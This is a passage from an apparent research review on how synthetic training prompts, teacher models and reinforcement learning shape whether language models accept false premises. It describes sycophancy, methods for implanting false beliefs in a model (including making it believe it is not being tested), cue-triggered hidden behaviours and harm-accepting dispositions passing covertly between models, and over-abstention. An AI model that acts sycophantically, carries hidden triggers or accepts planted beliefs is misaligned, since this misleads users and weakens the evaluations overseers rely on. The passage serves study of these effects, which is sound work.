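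The choice of teacher model probably matters a lot. GPT-4o, which Kessler and colleagues used to write both problems and answers, pushed back on 12% of the nonsense questions in BullshitBench, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed back on 91%. If similar gaps hold for ordinary false premises, the same flawed prompts could get mostly compliant answers from one teacher and mostly corrections from another. An old dataset also reflects how its teacher behaved at the time, even if newer models have improved.

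A teacher that objects more often isn't automatically better, because most synthetic prompts presumably have true premises. In the earlier example of a million prompts, 3% of which contain a false premise, a teacher with H = 0.60 and F = 0.10 would write 18,000 proper corrections and 97,000 needless ones. Proper corrections would be the majority only if F were below about 1.9%. Developers who add a warning about false premises to the teacher's prompt should therefore check how it changes answers to prompts with true premises, or they may train the student to over-correct.

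Training on replies from a model that is good at rejecting false premises doesn't guarantee that the new model will be good at it too. Orbis compared models from Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek, companies that Anthropic has said trained on large numbers of Claude's replies, with models that have no known connection to Claude. The two groups averaged 0.65 and 0.66 out of 2 on BullshitBench, while Claude models averaged 1.35. The comparison covers only six settings of models from the three companies, and nobody outside those companies knows how many of the Claude replies corrected a false premise. If nearly all of the replies answered sound questions, the models trained on them had little chance to learn when to object.

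## Does fine-tuning on replies that accept a premise teach the habit?

Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a model on prompts from a complication pipeline and then tested it on false premises. In the closest experiment, from September 2026, researchers changed some of the replies in a fine-tuning set but none of the prompts. Other groups have trained models to treat false statements as true, or studied what a model learns from questions it can't answer.

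### Same prompts, different replies

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of post-training data. They then changed 1,600 of the examples (2.5%) and trained each model again from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order. Any consistent difference between the two versions of a model should come from the changed examples.

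To choose the examples, they used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They collected 300 questions that a model should not simply answer, most of them with false premises or no known answer, and paired each with a short abstaining reply. Let f be the average log-probability that the model gives to those replies. The influence of a training example z is

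I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on z, ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. Giving z more weight moves the parameters roughly in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z). The score is positive if that movement makes the abstaining replies more likely and negative if it makes them less likely.

In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply says that she is fictional. In a low-scoring example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them confidently.

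Luo and colleagues took 1,600 examples from either the top or the bottom of the ranking and tried four changes: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, replacing the replies with abstentions, and replacing the replies with agreement to do as asked. They tested the resulting models on 1,800 questions from AbstentionBench, which includes questions with and without definite answers, and used a judge model to classify whether each reply abstained.

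Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Training on abstaining replies made all four models abstain more, and training on agreeing replies made them abstain less. The table shows the more effective version of the abstaining rewrite for each model. Luo and colleagues report how often the models abstained when they should have (H). We can use their accuracy figures to estimate roughly how often the models abstained needlessly (F), and then use both rates to estimate sensitivity and bias.

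| Model | H, before → after | F, before → after | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% → 49% | 14% → 26% | 0.7 → 0.6 | 0.7 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% → 63% | 14% → 27% | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 0.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% → 63% | 13% → 30% | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.7 → 0.1 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% → 63% | 11% → 25% | 1.1 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 0.2 |

Fine-tuning on the new replies sharply reduced the models' bias against objecting but hardly changed their sensitivity, which is their ability to recognise which questions warrant an objection. A learned habit of accepting premises should produce this pattern.

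These figures cover every type of question in the benchmark. Luo and colleagues plot the results for false premises alone but don't give numbers. Fine-tuning on replies rewritten to abstain substantially raised abstention on false premises across the models, generally by clearly more than rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same way. Fine-tuning on replies that agreed with the premise greatly reduced abstention.

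However, on questions that lacked necessary context, the chosen examples did no better than random ones, and often did worse. Luo and colleagues had picked the examples using questions that mostly had false premises or unknown answers, and the benefit did not carry over to missing premises. Findings about missing premises may likewise not apply to false ones.

The agreeing replies are also unlike anything a pipeline's teacher would write, because they come from a pool of 20 stock sentences such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." None of these sentences answers the question or accepts a premise. A student that repeated one to the person with flu would count as not abstaining, even though it hadn't recommended an antibiotic. The abstaining replies are just as generic, so a student that copied them perfectly still wouldn't tell the user which premise was false.

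The effect also depends on which examples get the changed replies. Abstaining replies raised H by 14 to 21 points when used on the chosen examples, but by only 0 to 5 points on random ones. The effect of false premises from a pipeline would presumably be somewhere between the two, since nobody selects them for maximum effect but they resemble the questions on which the student should object.

### Why deletion did so little

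Deleting a training example removes its effect on the model, while rewriting its reply also adds a new effect in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on a confident reply moves a model 1 unit away from abstaining, and training on an explicit abstention moves it 9 units towards abstaining. Deleting the confident reply would then shift the model 1 unit towards abstaining, and replacing it with the abstention would shift it 10 units.

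When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with abstaining replies in place of the originals, the negative scores became positive. But influence functions describe only very small changes in an example's weight, so they may poorly predict what happens when a developer removes 1,600 examples and trains from scratch.

Changing the reply in a training example also has little effect if the new reply does the same thing as the old one. The researchers selected the prompts that the model's internal activity most clearly marked as unanswerable. Adding abstentions to these prompts achieved little, probably because many already had abstaining replies, but replacing their replies with agreement had a large effect.

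If the same is true of false premises, deleting flawed prompts from a dataset will help less than attaching corrections to them. That would support the hypothesis that the harm comes from a lack of objections. But the evidence is only indirect, because most of the deleted examples probably contained no false premise.

The results also confirm that ordinary benchmarks can miss such changes. The smallest model's score on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 38.7% to between 36% and 37%, whether the new replies abstained or agreed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, every version scored within 0.2 points of the original.

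Another experiment, on refusals of harmful requests, suggests that models can learn to be agreeable from prompts that have little to do with the test. The researchers added agreeing replies to randomly chosen examples in the training data of OLMo2-7B. Its score on a set of harmful prompts, where higher is safer, fell from 0.79 to 0.35. Choosing the examples by influence lowered the score only slightly more, to 0.33. If accepting false premises spreads in the same way, a student model could learn to go along with users from a teacher model's answers to questions without false premises.

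### Training a model to believe what it reads

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it. They often fine-tune it on thousands of synthetic documents that treat the false claim as true, but each new claim needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any statement placed inside a special tag at the start of its prompt.

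Each of their main training examples was a tagged statement followed by a document, such as a news article or textbook passage, that took the statement for granted. Only the document counted towards the training objective. The researchers included some true statements so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. To test the model, they tagged false statements it had never seen and asked it questions about them. They counted a reply as showing belief only if it relied on the statement without naming the prompt as its source.

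Before this training, Qwen3-8B passed this test on simple questions 9% of the time. Training on 100 different facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. Repeating the same facts helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the rate rose only from 21% with one document per fact to 32% with 500. A complication pipeline produces many different premises with only one or a few answers to each, which is the kind of variety that helped most here.

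The held-out statements came from the same generator as the training statements, which probably made them easier to accept. On claims from two public datasets, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after training on 4,000.

The trained model was also more likely to keep asserting the statement after a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted it. It did so in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Accepting a false premise from one source can also lead a model to reject a true one from another. In one example, the trained model's tag stated that Tom Hanks had retired from acting in February 2026 to make pottery. When asked about his upcoming films, the model replied that he had none.

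Whether models showed the behaviour only when the tag was present depended on the rest of the training data. Models trained on the documents alone went along with false facts at least 56% of the time even without the tag. Sutradhar and Roger reduced this rate by adding ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers. A typical fine-tuning set contains many prompts without false premises, which might similarly limit how far a habit of accepting them spreads.

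They also examined the model's internal activity with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates that activity into likely words. At each position, they counted how many of the ten most likely words meant something like "false" or "wrong". For false statements in an ordinary system prompt, without the tag, the average count fell from 1.74 before training to between 0.31 and 0.34 afterwards. Inside the tag, it fell almost to zero. Training therefore seems to have weakened the internal signs of doubt even without the tag, although the lens is an indirect measure.

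This work shows that developers can train a model to accept unfamiliar false statements, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by accident. The tag puts the falsehood openly at the start of the prompt, whereas a user's question presupposes it. The researchers also trained on hundreds of thousands of purpose-written documents, and adding short question-and-answer pairs that followed the false fact did not raise the belief rate. Model size may matter too. A model with 27 billion parameters went along with about 90% of the statements but nearly always named the prompt as its source, and it went along without naming the prompt no more than 20% of the time.

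### Learning a false fact or learning a habit

A student model trained on the bee example might learn that queens collect nectar, which would make only its answers about bees wrong. It might instead learn to answer questions without checking their premises, and that habit could also affect its answer to the question about flu.

One flawed example is unlikely to teach a model the false fact it contains. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model typically began to accept a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A false premise about bees would appear in only a handful of prompts, even if it survived four rounds of rewriting.

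Slocum and colleagues also tried synthetic conversations in place of documents. In one, a user is planning a course for apprentice chefs and asks for reading on baking temperatures, and the assistant insists on 450°F. Training only on the assistant's replies, as developers usually do, instilled the false fact less effectively. Training on the user's messages too worked as well as training on documents.

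The model therefore seems to have learned part of the fact by predicting the user's words. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict those words, so a false premise that appears only in the prompt is unlikely to become a belief. It still can if the reply repeats it, as a compliant reply about the foraging queen would. But thousands of flawed prompts about different subjects would mostly contain different falsehoods, while their replies would all go along with the user. A student is therefore more likely to learn that habit than any particular false belief.

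A model can also learn to give wrong answers while still distinguishing them from true ones. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. Afterwards, the models' probabilities for multiple-choice options still distinguished the true answer from the wrong ones, but their free-form answers were about as wrong as the training data. A student could likewise pick "queens don't forage" as the true option in a multiple-choice question and still explain why queens forage less in late summer.

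Such training may do broader damage when it contradicts what the student has already learned. In all four subjects, the more strongly the training answers contradicted what a model had learned, the more misaligned it became, meaning that it behaved badly in ways unrelated to those subjects. Its replies to neutral questions also became more dishonest and overconfident. If this holds for premises, a compliant answer about the queen would do more harm to a student that has learned about worker bees than to one that hasn't. But the models in this study were trained on plainly wrong answers, and a few false premises scattered among sound prompts may have no such effect.

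### Copying the replies to unfamiliar questions

The idea that models copy such replies goes back to Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked what a model learns from fine-tuning questions that it doesn't have the knowledge to answer. It can't work out each answer, but it can learn what sort of reply such questions usually get. In supervised fine-tuning, the best single guess is the distribution P that minimises

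−Σᵢ log P(sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the replies sᵢ to all the unfamiliar questions. The minimum is reached when P matches how often each reply occurs. Suppose that the teacher accepts the premise in 900 unfamiliar prompts and corrects it in 100. A student that gives acceptance a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33 on this choice, compared with 0.69 if it gives each kind of reply a probability of 0.5. Kang and colleagues proposed that models learn this guess during training and fall back on it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

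They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B. In a multiple-choice experiment, half of the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and half had C, while the answers to the familiar ones were split evenly among all four letters. On new questions, the model's guesses moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also split evenly among all four letters, its guesses spread over all four.

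An experiment with trivia questions is more relevant to objections. The researchers trained three models on the same questions but with different replies:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said that it didn't know.
- With the same number of "I don't know" replies spread over questions at random, it said so about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

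The random condition shows that the placement of objections matters as well as their number. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. Their model guessed on unfamiliar questions when training penalized abstaining as much as a wrong answer, and abstained when training didn't penalize it.

On this theory, a student will copy its teacher's acceptance of premises that the student can't judge. Pipelines that push prompts towards rare subjects would produce more such premises, especially for small students. The theory applies less clearly to premises that the student knows to be false, because the student could in principle recognise them and learn to respond differently. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the habit extends to these premises.

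### Forgetting can look like the same habit

Students may also accept false premises because fine-tuning has damaged their knowledge. Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues measured this damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Its accuracy on these other facts first reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

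They considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer regardless of what it knew, it might have run out of room for facts, or new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To separate these, they taught it that invented places belong to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena". Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, the realistic names had cost the model 39 points on what it knew before, while the identifiers cost 4 points at most. With 10,000 facts, intermediate names had intermediate effects:

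| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a store that links a representation of each subject to an answer. Learning a new fact about subject j changes the score of a candidate answer for an old subject h by approximately

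change = A × ρ

where A depends on the answers involved and ρ is the overlap between the model's representations of j and h. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier has much less overlap with Milan, so it does little harm.

The researchers argue that a learned tendency to answer regardless would have caused similar damage with either kind of name. This doesn't rule out a model learning to guess only about things that look like cities. The result also doesn't refute the theory of Kang and colleagues, which concerns questions that are unfamiliar at test time, because Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had known well. Both effects could occur in the same model.

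Fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose prompts were the seeds for Evol-Instruct, also caused forgetting. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, but only 2.6 points below the base model. When training kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself, accuracy was 1.7 points below that peak. A student model could therefore become worse at spotting false premises even if none of its training prompts contained one.

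Dang, Hu and colleagues (*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2025) studied which unfamiliar facts most harm a model's factual accuracy. They invented people with birth years, death years, university subjects and universities, taught a model some of these facts, and then fine-tuned it on questions about these people. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as university subject, were about people the model didn't know, its accuracy on that attribute for people it did know fell by more than half. Even a small number of unfamiliar facts caused serious errors if the fine-tuning data contained no familiar facts of the same type.

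After this training, the models attended less to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, and less to questions with similar meaning. Both findings could matter for complicated prompts. A model can catch the mistake in the bee question only if it attends to the word "queen", much as people have to notice "Moses" in the question about the ark. Prompts from the same pipeline also often share stock phrases, so errors might spread between them. Dang and colleagues did not test false premises, so this is a guess.

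Asking the student directly which bees collect nectar helps distinguish forgetting from a habit of accepting premises, because only a student that has forgotten the fact will also get the direct question wrong.

### When instruction tuning makes models abstain too much

Fine-tuning can also push models the other way. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems whose conclusions were all definitely true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The researchers call this *abstention inflation*. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

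Ling and colleagues compared versions of Olmo-3-7B. The extra option raised the internal probability of "Unknown" most in the version with supervised fine-tuning, less in the base model, and least in a version trained only with reinforcement learning. Among small Gemma models, instruction-tuned versions abstained more than base versions, but this gap largely closed in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches models to imitate the surface form of abstention, because the training data give the same reply to unanswerable questions and merely hard ones.

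Some of the abstentions were probably justified, however. When the researchers removed the extra option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%. If a model knew the answer to a share k of these questions and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

which gives k = 0.32. On that simple assumption, the models really didn't know the answer to about two thirds of the questions on which they had abstained.

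These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning always makes models more compliant. They don't show that fine-tuned models are good at catching false premises, because the prompt itself suggested abstaining. A user who asks which antibiotic clears up flu fastest usually doesn't include "none" as an option. The same model could choose "Unknown" too often when it is a listed option and still name an antibiotic when it isn't. A multiple-choice test that included "the question has a false premise" as an option could therefore overstate how often a model objects in ordinary conversation.

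## Could the student pick up the habit from the teacher alone?

If a model accepts more false premises after fine-tuning on complicated prompts, the cause could be the flawed prompts or the teacher that wrote the replies. The model has trained on thousands of replies by that one teacher. If the teacher is accommodating in general, its sound answers to sound questions might be enough to make the student accommodating too.

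It may seem unlikely that an answer about photosynthesis could pass on a habit of going along with people. But students can acquire a teacher's preferences even from lists of numbers that the teacher generated, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out a partial explanation for the case where teacher and student start from the same model. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its habit, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in the model's output on a given prompt. If the student trains to match the teacher's outputs, its first step is roughly

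d = E[JᵀJ]Δ

where E is the average over the training prompts. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is then

Δ · d = E[‖JΔ‖²] ≥ 0

The overlap is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and the first step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. But the overlap is zero if the habit doesn't change the outputs on those prompts (JΔ = 0), so sound questions can transmit a habit only if it changes the answers to them, even slightly.

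### Neutral data that made a model cave in

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied one form of *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then measured how often a model abandoned its correct answer after an objection such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake."

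For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during *preference training*, in which the developer supplies two replies to each prompt and trains the model to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen reply, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply.

The researchers kept the prompts from that half and trained 15 students on replies from different pairs of teachers. Let s₁ be the rate at which the writer of the chosen replies caves in, and s₂ the rate for the writer of the rejected replies. In theory, preference training rewards a reply according to how much likelier it is to come from the first writer than from the second, so the researchers used

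ln(s₁/s₂)

to predict the student's rate. It explained 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). The table shows six of the pairs, with each teacher's own rate in brackets. Before preference training, the student's rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen replies from | Rejected replies from | ln(s₁/s₂) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
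| OLMo2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| OLMo2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The students did not simply copy the teacher whose replies they learned to prefer. Qwen3-14B accepted false premises only 5.3% of the time, but its student did so 36.5% of the time, because the contrast between Qwen3-14B and the model it was paired with, Qwen3-0.6B, was large. Llama-3.1-8B accepted false premises far more often but barely changed its student, because the model it was paired with had a similar weakness. These figures come from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 35% for Qwen3-14B's student.

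Larger models also write better replies, so the students might have been responding to quality. The two OLMo2 pairs suggest that quality isn't the whole explanation, because in those pairs the smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student that learned to prefer its replies caved in more. Swapping teachers can come with lower accuracy, though. The student in the last row almost never caved in, but it answered only 39% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58% for the student in the first row.

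Another comparison shows how easy it is to blame the wrong part of a dataset. The preference data for Tülu 3 lowered that model's rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write new replies, the rate rose to 27%.

Complication pipelines mostly supply data for supervised fine-tuning, where the effect was smaller. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the chosen replies alone raised its rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the rise from preference training. No matching run used replies from a less sycophantic teacher, so some of that increase may come from the extra fine-tuning.

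The data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputed a fact, and none in which the model gave in. A judge model did find 8,788 prompts that conveyed a user's false belief, sometimes by presupposing it. When only one of the two replies endorsed the belief, that reply was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Yet the student became more willing to abandon a right answer.

This makes the study weaker evidence about false premises than it first appears, because a model can reject a false premise at the outset and still cave in under pressure. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives an example in which a model corrects the premise that swimming straight after eating causes dangerous cramps, holds its position through three rounds of pushback, and gives in on the fifth turn. The students of Blank and colleagues may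 have become better at the initial correction and worse at defending it, but the researchers did not test this.

Filtering out up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it. If a habit of accepting false premises spread through data in the same way, deleting flawed prompts would leave most of the habit in place.

### Correct answers to science questions

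*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested something closer to the case where a student learns from sound answers to sound questions. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, teaching one to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered science and maths questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen trained students only on correct answers to questions that every version could answer correctly.

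The students started from different base models than their teachers, so the shared-starting-point argument does not apply to them. Tang and Yen tested them on scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
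|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 28% | 45% | 52% |

All three students picked up their teachers' tendencies, even though they had seen the same questions and only correct answers. Comparing a student with its own score in the "before training" column can't measure the teacher's influence. Ministral-8B avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before, which would make the teacher seem to have made it more cautious. But it avoided harm less often than it did after learning from the unmodified teacher, and a developer would need that comparison to see the harm-accepting teacher's effect.

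The effect was less reliable when Tang and Yen repeated the procedure with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers. The gap between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers was 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral-8B and less than 1 for Granite-4.1-8B. The students' behaviour also didn't shift consistently on tests of refusing harmful requests, so a teacher's habit can pass to a student without changing related behaviour.

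Part of the signal was in a few ordinary words. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two Qwen3-32B teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often at words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training objective reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite-4.1-8B. Leaving out the same number of other positions did not reduce it consistently. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the gap. A developer who read the answers would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

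Students also picked up the disposition without training on any text the teacher wrote. In one experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them, much as NVIDIA's specialist models score Nemotron 3.5's answers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 28% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 36% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 33% and 43%.

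Later preference training on general safety data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Afterward, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 39% of the time, up from 31%, while the student of the unmodified teacher did so 52% of the time.

Tang and Yen deliberately trained their teachers to differ, so ordinary teachers may influence students less. Blank and colleagues used released models without modifying them.

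### Broad properties and rare responses

The teacher's habits in these experiments could have affected many kinds of answers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad property of this kind with a response the teacher gave only in rare circumstances.

For the broad property, they trained teachers on difficult exam questions. Students then learned from 3,000 of a teacher's answers to ordinary questions, or from 3,000 of its number sequences. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the average score of four students rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after training on the ordinary answers and to 29.4% after training on the numbers. These gains are small, since five points is only about ten questions. A control on the smallest student supports the result for ordinary answers. Its score rose by 5.1 points with answers from the exam-trained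 teacher, but did not rise with answers from a teacher without that training. Number sequences from the same two teachers raised its score by 3.5 and 2.0 points respectively, so much of that improvement did not come from the exam training.

For the rare response, the teachers were trained to behave normally unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and then to reply in an unusual way. They did so almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text did not learn the habit. They gave the unusual reply to 1.72% of prompts with the cue, compared with 2.19% for models without that training.

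The result was different when students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just the token it had picked. They gave the unusual reply 20.47% of the time on average, and 85.5% of the time in the most favourable setting. These probabilities include tokens the teacher could have picked but didn't, so they can carry traces of a response that never appears in its text. Most of these results come from a single training run, but the difference is large and occurs in both model families tested.

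Complication pipelines usually save the teacher's text but not its probabilities. If premise correction is like the unusual reply, a student will not learn it from even the best teacher unless the prompts include false premises for the teacher to correct.

### Which kind is premise correction?

A teacher's readiness to object could show even in its answers to questions with no false premise. A careful teacher might mention exceptions, say how strong the evidence is, or point out that a popular explanation is disputed, while an accommodating one might leave all of this out. The student could then learn the habit from answers throughout the data, as it would a broad disposition, and not only from explicit corrections of false premises, which may be rare.

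Research on sycophancy gives some reason to doubt that agreeableness is a single disposition. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares a model's internal activity when it agrees with a user who is wrong and when it agrees with one who is right. The patterns are similar in the early layers but diverge from about the tenth, and the pattern for flattery is largely separate throughout. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguish three modes of sycophancy that produce similar text but differ clearly inside the model. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically in 93% of cases when the prompt had a casual framing, but in only 5% with a neutral framing and 2% with an expert one. A student could therefore inherit a teacher's flattery, or its agreeableness in casual chat, without becoming more likely to accept false premises in a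 technical question.

Separate traits can still influence one another. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers simple preferences, such as a favourite colour, and trained students on unrelated output. In 678 of 900 cases (75%), the student shifted more towards another answer of the same kind than towards the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could shift its student more towards green than towards emerald. By analogy, a teacher that flatters users but corrects their mistakes might produce a student that does both somewhat differently. But a favourite colour is much simpler than a way of handling mistakes, and the students in this study started from the same model as their teachers.

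Of these studies, Madl's comes closest to testing premise acceptance. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. The student learned to match the teacher's output probabilities on prompts that contained such claims, but the training objective left out words of agreement and correction such as "yes" and "wrong". The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. So a student can pick up a conditional habit even when the most obvious evidence of it is missing, at least when the prompts meet the condition and the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Madl did not test unrelated prompts, and the users stated their claims instead of presupposing them.

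Premise correction may well combine both kinds of property. In signal detection terms, a model needs a threshold for objecting and an ability to tell false premises from true ones. The threshold could be a broad disposition that sound answers transmit. Learning which premises to object to probably requires seeing examples of false ones, along with the facts that contradict them. If so, an accommodating teacher could make a student more accommodating through clean prompts, but a teacher that corrects premises well could not pass on that skill that way. This would fit Orbis's finding that models reportedly trained on many of Claude's replies were no better than others at rejecting nonsense, although that comparison was small.

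The student models in Mansurov and colleagues' study failed to learn a new response, which doesn't show that a student would lose a skill it already had. Many base models were presumably exposed to plenty of corrections during pretraining. Whether fine-tuning on sound questions erodes their ability to correct false premises is a separate question, because forgetting could occur even with an ideal teacher.

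None of these researchers trained students on complicated prompts and then measured how often they accepted false premises, so the size of the teacher's contribution is unknown. It could be large enough to mislead anyone who changes the prompts and the teacher together. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their TruthfulQA comparison by having ChatGPT answer both the plain and the rewritten prompts. A difference between students trained on those two sets of answers can't come from a difference in teachers, although it might disappear or reverse with a teacher that objects to false premises more often. Researchers would have to vary the prompts and the teacher separately to find out.

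## What does reinforcement learning on flawed or always solvable questions do?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies and learns from which ones are rewarded. If a question has a false premise, a reply that points this out may get no reward, because the scoring program checks for an answer. Objecting to a sound question also gets no reward. Training on either kind of question could therefore teach a model to stop objecting, and researchers have trained models on each kind.

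### How a bad question earns a full reward

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of one model against each other, without people supplying questions or checking answers. One copy, the questioner, wrote competition-style maths problems, and the other, the solver, tried to answer them.

The solver attempts each new question ten times, and the most common answer counts as the right one. If p is the share of attempts that gave that answer, the questioner's reward is

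1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Without the penalty, the reward is 0 when all ten attempts agree and 1 when exactly five do. The idea is to find questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The trained questioner then writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which between three and seven attempts agree. The solver trains on these, earning 1 for a reply that matches the most common answer and 0 for any other, and the cycle starts again.

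A sound question must be hard enough to split the solver's attempts to earn the full reward, but an invalid question can split them without being hard. For example, the rectangle question gives one side as 5 cm and no other length. If five attempts assume a square and answer 25, and the other five assume various other lengths, the question earns the full reward, passes the filter and enters the training set with 25 as its label. Training then rewards the solver for assuming a square, but not for asking about the other side.

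The loop could in principle reward objections too, since "not enough information" would become the label if it were the most common final answer. But the process strengthens whatever the solver already does most consistently, so a solver that tends to guess will train itself to keep guessing.

### What happened to the questions

Huang and colleagues expected their filter to remove ill-posed questions, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. But *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by R-Zero's lead author, found that by the fifth round, questions that passed the filter were less likely to be valid than questions overall. The study ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth,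 and was only 27.6% among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter.

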